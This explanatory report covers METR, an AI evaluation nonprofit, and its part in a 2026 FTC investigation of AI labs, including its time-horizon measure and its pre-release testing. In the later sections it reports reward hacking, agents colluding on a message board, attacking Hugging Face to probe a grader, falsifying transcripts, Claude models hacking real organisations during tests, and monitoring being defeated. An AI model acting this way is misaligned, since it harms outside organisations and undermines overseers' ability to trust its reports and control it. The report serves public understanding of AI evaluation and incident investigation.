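# METR in the FTC's 2026 investigation of AI companies

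## What METR and the FTC are

On 30 September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. An FTC official listed METR, a small nonprofit that tests AI models, among the organisations that would receive formal demands for information. METR sells nothing to consumers, and the FTC is not known to have publicly explained why it included METR.

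OpenAI and Anthropic are labs, the usual word for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Much of the recent worry about them concerns AI agents, which are AI models that take actions by themselves, such as running code or using websites, to finish a task. Both labs have reported cases of their agents escaping from testing environments and carrying out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

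An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A model may, for example, be able to break into a server but never try. Labs evaluate their own models, but they have an interest in how the results look, so there is demand for independent evaluators. These are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, and METR is one of the best known.

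### METR's origin, staff and role

METR, pronounced "meter", is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation led by the researcher Paul Christiano that worked on the theory of alignment, or how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. According to the group's announcements, excerpted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, ARC hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and set up a team, ARC Evals, to explore how outsiders might evaluate cutting-edge models. The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC. On 4 December that year it became a standalone nonprofit and took its present name, according to the dated list of posts in METR's *Updates*. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, based in Berkeley, California.

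Barnes is METR's founder and chief executive. METR's *Beth Barnes*, a staff profile, lists earlier work with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. It also lists work at OpenAI, where she helped develop safety targets and checked code models for misalignment before release. She therefore once worked for one of the two labs that the FTC has named. This is common because the field is young, and most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a lab. METR's president, Chris Painter, was previously a technology and national security fellow at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to METR's *Chris Painter*, he leads the organisation's dealings with governments and labs.

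METR is small. In November 2026 its website listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, plus its leadership and a policy team. METR says it studies whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured what agents can do on a computer. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It works with the labs to apply these methods in evaluations, incident investigations and other assessments that it publishes.

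METR has also helped to shape the labs' own rules. A week after announcing its departure from ARC, the team published a description of responsible scaling policies, under which a lab commits to stronger safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable. By February 2025, METR could list safety policies from eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR had prototyped the idea behind many of these policies, though it did not write them. It therefore knows the labs' safety commitments through policy work as well as testing, which could help an agency compare what labs promised with what they did.

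### Funding and free access to models

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative of TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous AI capabilities, including about $17 million for work at METR.

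METR's listed donors now include The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. They also include the AI Security Institute, a British government body. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Donors have become a political matter for AI evaluators. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good.

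METR states that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". According to its *Why donate?*, METR also cannot accept a donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs, even with the employee's own money.

METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text in which labs measure and bill the use of their models, so free ones are worth money. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but gives no cash value for them.

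Some of this help is unavoidable, because nobody outside a lab can test an unreleased model unless the lab provides access, and long agent tests use a great many tokens. But METR also uses the free tokens for research and engineering, so the labs' help goes beyond what is needed to test their own products. It is fair to say that METR's policy is to take no funding from labs, if funding means cash, but wrong to say that it takes no support from them. To address the concern this raises, METR has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it undertakes to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on the companies.

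METR has become more dependent on access since the FTC's announcement. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

This access gives METR confidential information about other companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report assessed the danger from AI agents inside the labs, using the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and nonpublic information about how those companies use them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which cover technical findings, METR's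 relationships with labs and its funding. Under the strictest rules, only the researchers directly involved may know about a nonpublic model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Any FTC demand for METR's files could cover this material.

### The FTC and the steps of an investigation

The FTC is the US agency that protects consumers and competition. It has no general mandate over AI safety. Its consumer cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, and unfair if it does them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. An AI agent breaking into a stranger's server is not, on its face, a consumer matter, but it could become one if, for example, a lab had told customers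 that its systems were secure when it had reason to know otherwise.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC. A senior FTC official told the New York Post that Ferguson had started the investigation (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new task force on AI.

The accounts of when the investigation began do not fully agree. The agency told CBS News that it opened the investigation in the summer. The official who spoke to the Post on 30 September said it opened "a few weeks ago", but also said it opened before the Hugging Face incident, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. OpenAI disclosed that incident in July, well over a few weeks earlier, so the official may have been speaking loosely. The date matters because an investigation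 that began before the incident cannot have begun as a response to it.

News reports often run together three different acts of the agency:

- Opening an investigation means that the agency has decided to look into something. It requires no finding that anyone broke the law, and many investigations end without further action.
- Demanding evidence is how the agency finds out what happened. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, a formal FTC order, similar to a subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. The recipient has to respond, or else contest the demand.
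- Bringing a case comes later, if at all. The commissioners vote to issue or file a complaint that accuses a particular party of breaking the law, and that party can then settle or defend itself.

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, along with marketing materials and details of privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The request for marketing materials fits an inquiry into deception, since investigators would need to know what the companies told the public to judge whether it was true. The FTC also plans to compel top AI executives to testify about their products.

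The same person told Curi that demands to "third party AI organizations" would follow later. METR fits that description, but Curi names none of the organisations, so the report is not evidence that METR had received a demand by then, or that METR's demand would resemble those sent to the labs.

### Target and witness

A target is a party whose own conduct is under investigation, while a witness is a party that investigators ask for evidence about others. When an agency investigates a company for fraud, for example, it may order the company's bank to hand over account records without suspecting the bank. The order to the bank can look much like the order to the company, so a civil investigative demand sent to METR would not by itself show whether METR was a target or a witness, although the questions in it might. A party can also be both. A witness can become a target if its files contain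 evidence of its own misconduct, and an agency can ask a party about both its own conduct and that of others from the start.

On the day the news broke, METR was also a witness at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. Painter appeared at 2:30 that afternoon before a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, alongside the head of Apollo Research (another evaluator), a law professor and an executive of the security company Dragos, according to the committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he thanked the senators for inviting him. Unlike such an invitation, an FTC demand carries legal force and the agency chooses the questions.

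The first reports on the FTC's plans left unclear whether METR was a subject of the investigation or a witness. Capelouto and Gold (2026) wrote in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency was investigating the labs and "a prominent safety watchdog", which treats METR as a subject. According to Constantin, CBS News reported that the FTC planned to request information from the companies, including METR. That wording is compatible with METR being a witness, though it wrongly calls METR a company.

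It is unclear whether the FTC's naming of METR makes it a target, a witness or both. METR could plausibly be a witness because it has confidential knowledge of the labs. It would be a target only if the FTC thought it had done something that might be unlawful. No official has publicly described any such conduct, but the agency has not publicly ruled it out either.

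## How METR tested AI models before the investigation

METR became well known for tests that it can run on any public model, but it also learns about the labs from evidence they share in confidence. That evidence is harder for an agency to get from anyone other than METR or the labs.

### How the time horizon works

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are hard to interpret. A score of 60% means little to someone who has not seen the problems, and new models soon get nearly full marks on any fixed set. Human working time puts a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025 on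 the same scale.

The 2025 study used 170 tasks, mostly in software. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take a minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity on most of these tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR had no successful times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

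AI agents attempted the same tasks about eight times each. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks scored on a sliding scale, an agent had to reach a human standard to succeed.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between certainty and zero:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, every doubling counts as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

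Suppose that an invented agent attempts four tasks eight times each:

| Time a skilled person needs | Successes in 8 runs | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 87.5% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 62.5% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 37.5% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 12.5% | 13% |

With base-2 logarithms, the best-fitting curve has a β of about 0.62 and an h of two hours. The agent's time horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the four tasks takes two hours. The curve crosses 80% at about 26 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

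A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

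### Results from 2025 and 2026

When METR published the method in March 2025, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. The paper's current version includes OpenAI's o3, which METR added the following month and which had a horizon of about 110 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

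Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than the figure for any single model. Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so a set with many tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's figure but barely changes the trend's slope. They calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

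To see what had improved, METR read a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, but o1 did so in only two of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4, although o1's failures came on harder tasks.

Progress then sped up. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with a larger task set, METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of about 131 days, compared with 165 on the old set. METR also acknowledged that few of the tasks were still too hard for the newest models.

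Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the figure literally, because the test had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take humans. In May METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. So by the time of the FTC's announcement, METR could no longer learn much from its best-known test about how far ahead the strongest models were.

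METR published an update seven weeks after the announcement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on a larger set of tasks, including some that would probably take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. But METR also reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

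The new tests also included tasks that a computer cannot easily grade, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with none of the designs being useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

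### How far to trust the hours

METR's warnings about the time horizon are mostly about how its tasks differ from real jobs. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people METR timed had never seen the projects before. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers.

When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors, who were less familiar with it, took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times, so a time horizon based on the maintainers' times would have been much shorter.

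Automatic grading also overstates what agents can do. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its page for less polished research, that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. Kwa and colleagues had earlier scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones.

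METR has also had to correct a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which Alexander Barry explained in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders have been able to recheck its results. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

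*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the human task times, which METR treats as exactly known. In the 2025 study, nearly half of the human attempts at the longer tasks failed, and METR's averages leave those attempts out. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

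The evidence that models are improving fast is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

### Cheating and the pre-release tests

A time horizon describes what a model can do, not whether it does what people want. But METR still has to watch how a model behaves to measure its ability, because a model that cheats on a task gets credit for work it has not done. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a way to score highly without doing the task as intended.

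In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that it had tested o3 before its release and found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST tasks, though it warned that it might have missed some cases. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where o3 eventually cheated in every run of one task. METR suggested that this might be because o3 could see the whole scoring program on those tasks, which made the program easier to get around. METR noticed similar behaviour in another OpenAI model, o1, and in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

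METR has since begun routinely checking for cheating in its time horizon tests. It now runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, a further worry was that the model might deliberately do badly on tests to seem less dangerous. METR used an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be doing this, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same review found many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, though it was relying partly on the company's word.

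METR also studied whether anyone would notice a misbehaving agent. In an experiment described in its *February 2026 progress report*, an agent worked on a second task alongside its assigned one, and another model reviewed its actions and tried to catch it. The reviewer's success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models.

All tests of conduct have the problem that models may recognise them. In November 2026, after examining 19 tests of conduct and 36 tests of ability, METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often notice that a setting looks fake or that a task is a trap. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence.

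METR continued testing unreleased models up to the week of the FTC's announcement. Its list of updates includes summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. On 23 September, METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. METR published these conclusions in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, almost six weeks after the FTC confirmed its investigation.

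### Evidence from inside the labs

From late 2025 METR relied more on what labs showed it and less on its own tests alone. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot "sabotage risk report" in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might work against it. METR reviewed another sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. In May it reviewed the part of a broader Anthropic risk report that covered automated research and development, the possibility that AI will take over the work of building better AI.

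This kind of review is more like refereeing a paper than running an experiment. METR reads the company's argument, decides whether the evidence supports it and publishes its view.

METR did not always agree with Anthropic. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, after the FTC's announcement, but it covers models Anthropic had before the announcement.

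In March 2026 METR also published the results of a more adversarial exercise, in which one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the widest of these projects before the summer's incidents, covered agents inside four labs from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to the report, the labs let METR read the models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Outsiders rarely see this reasoning, which can reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out.

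METR organised its findings around whether agents inside a lab had the means, motive and opportunity to do deliberate harm. It concluded that agents could plausibly have all three to run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter article on METR's report. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents cheated, exceeded their instructions or deceived the people in charge of them. It also found that fairly simple techniques could defeat the labs' monitoring.

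The 44 incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave, because the total number of tasks they performed is not known. They also cannot show which lab's agents are worst. But they may be the most relevant thing METR had published for an agency interested in what the labs knew about their agents before the summer.

### Who controls what METR publishes

Labs have set different conditions on their help for different projects. For Mythos 5.2, METR worked under an unpaid agreement limited to AI research and development. It could send the model tasks over the internet, and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

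Anthropic had stronger rights over another review of its August risk report, on the danger of its models acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could remove any passage or veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. The more serious limit was that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not check the facts behind it.

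For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each lab. The labs then approved which of their non-public evidence could appear in the public version, according to METR's announcement, which backlist carried in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the labs had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. The private reports probably contain more detail about individual labs than the public one.

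Much deeper access came only after the FTC's announcement, and it still did not include full freedom to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic described the October 2026 arrangement as "employee-like access" and said it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

METR's first assessment under high access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings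 depended on those redactions. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers cannot check METR's interpretation of that evidence and have to trust it.

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, so the result comes out no earlier than the lab's release date. METR warns that a significant amount of time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it.

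METR therefore has secrets to protect, and attackers have targeted its systems. In March 2026 they stole a key that METR used to pay for public models and ran up a large bill. In May they probed its public-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. In *Update on Security at METR*, dated 31 August 2026, METR said it believes the attackers saw no sensitive information in either case. METR also reported that an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had attacked outsiders during its own evaluations, and promised a fuller account.

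### System cards and the press

METR is best known for a chart that plots each model's time horizon against its release date. Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, quoted in Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph*, described the benchmark as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

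The press has often simplified the chart. In February 2026, days after METR added Claude Opus 4.6, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The chart shows the length of tasks a model can manage, and doubling that length does not obviously make the model twice as good. Newsroom America gave the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which is closer to the later results than to the seven months METR first published.

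METR's findings on unreleased models have often reached the public through system cards, in which a lab describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. METR's published summary on Mythos 5.2, for example, is the text that Anthropic had already printed in the model's system card, after the edits that the agreement allowed.

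## The agent security incidents of 2026 and METR's part in examining them

An agent security incident is a case where an AI agent reaches or attacks real computer systems outside its test or task. Several became public between July and September 2026, though not in the order they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems during a test | January | 9 September |
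| Three other Claude models break into the systems of three organisations during tests | April at the earliest | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face for weaknesses | May | After OpenAI's July disclosure |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face on a large scale | 11–13 July | 21 July |
| Agents in a British government test act against real people and organisations | 25–28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used METR to investigate such incidents, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, which is based on Reuters reporting. This is right about OpenAI, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, covers the attack on Hugging Face. The claim about Anthropic was premature, because METR had agreed to investigate its incidents by the time of the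 FTC's announcement but still had no report on them in its list of posts on 5 November.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, in May, according to a Reuters report that Constantin cites. METR's investigation did not go back that far.

The July attack grew out of a test. On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but many discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. On 11 July hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face. They broke into its servers and reached private database records and code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

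OpenAI had some warning. On 26 June agents had gained administrator access to the same internal system, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage there. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the system with a fresh copy before approving the restart on 7 July. METR also notes that OpenAI, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

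Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. METR's job was to study how the agents had behaved and why.

### How METR came to investigate

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR wanted labs to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would examine what drove the agents' behaviour and how training produced it. By mid-August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to pay for incident investigations.

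METR and OpenAI agreed on terms the day after the proposal appeared. The analysis, which OpenAI had requested according to Fortune (2026), also involved Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. No law required OpenAI to give outsiders access, and Platformer described the step as voluntary.

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and they spent six days there in total. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit OpenAI added a much larger set, covering nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. METR substantially revised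 its report after each return visit.

In the end METR had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and it had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers. It took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

Three METR staff members had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that these assistants made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR saw no outright lying by the assistants, but was not confident that it would have caught any.

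### What METR concluded

METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The press figure of more than 1,000 agents hacking the platform therefore better matches the number of agents on the board than the number that took part in the attack, although METR counted only agents that had used the main board by 13 July.

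The trouble started with unsolvable exercises in ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving them. But they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

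Instead, the agents tried to fool the grader, and some attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the grader worked. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

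METR also looked for concealment. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning behind them concerned an imagined grader rather than human investigators. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions, but the evidence may be incomplete because more skilful falsifications would have been harder to find.

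### Where METR differed from OpenAI and what it could not see

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day. According to Fortune, OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the METR and Redwood report was 91. OpenAI used METR's work in its own analysis, and METR neither saw OpenAI's report beforehand nor was asked to check it, so the two reports do not independently confirm the same facts.

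OpenAI and METR differed on why the agents attacked. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI reported in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn about the grader, since many were already sure that their exercises had no legitimate solution. On METR's account, keeping the answers secret would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

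METR worked to a list of seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether they were in use inside OpenAI or only under test;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI requested the question about the test, and METR in effect answered yes because of the impossible exercises. That answer shifts some of the blame from the model to the test, but OpenAI chose the test and decided how many agents to run on it at once.

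The terms left out three subjects that METR had proposed in July: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the intrusion and the company's response. These omissions are serious for a consumer protection agency, because an agency judging whether a company took reasonable care would start with the company's safeguards and what it knew about earlier incidents.

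METR also could not run the prototype that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not test whether the prototype behaved differently under other circumstances. It saw only one transcript from before the shared system was replaced on 6 July, and no transcripts of the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. It had to ask OpenAI for data rather than retrieve it directly.

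OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning in the public report, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100.

METR admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission is a good reason to give more weight to its stated findings than to its lack of criticism on other points.

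Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune (2026), which reported the comparison, called for a regulator that could compel labs to hand over evidence. The criticism of the investigation's scope is fair, but there would have been no outside investigation without OpenAI's consent.

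### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Irregular, the outside partner in these tests, supplied the test environments. Anthropic mentioned METR only as a possible reviewer of what had gone wrong.

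All three incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and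 broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, whereas Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake. News reports that agents from both labs "escaped" their tests blur this difference.

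### Anthropic's change of view

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were part of the simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this.

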